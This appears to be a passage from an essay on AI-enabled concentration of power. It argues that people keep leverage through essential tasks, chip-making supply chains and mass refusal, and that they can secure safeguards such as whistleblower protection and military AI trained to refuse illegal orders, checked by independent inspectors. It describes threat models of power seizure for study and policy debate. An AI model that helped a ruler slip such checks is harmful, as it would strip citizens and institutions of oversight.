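People's leverage need not decline steadily, however. As long as AI cannot do a few essential tasks, the people who do them can halt the rest of the work, and they may be more powerful than before. Control over chip-making machines would remain a source of leverage until a leader could build them without the present suppliers, which may take much longer than automating an office. Ordinary people can also slow a company down without any government's help by refusing in large numbers to buy AI products, sell land for data centres or work for developers.

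Outsiders can also use temporary influence to obtain more lasting safeguards. Employees can demand protection for whistleblowers while their employers still need them. Voters can demand that armies train their AI systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the head of state, and that independent inspectors test whether the systems do refuse. A future ruler might still dismiss the inspectors, but that would be harder if several institutions had to consent and each had its own access to capable AI.
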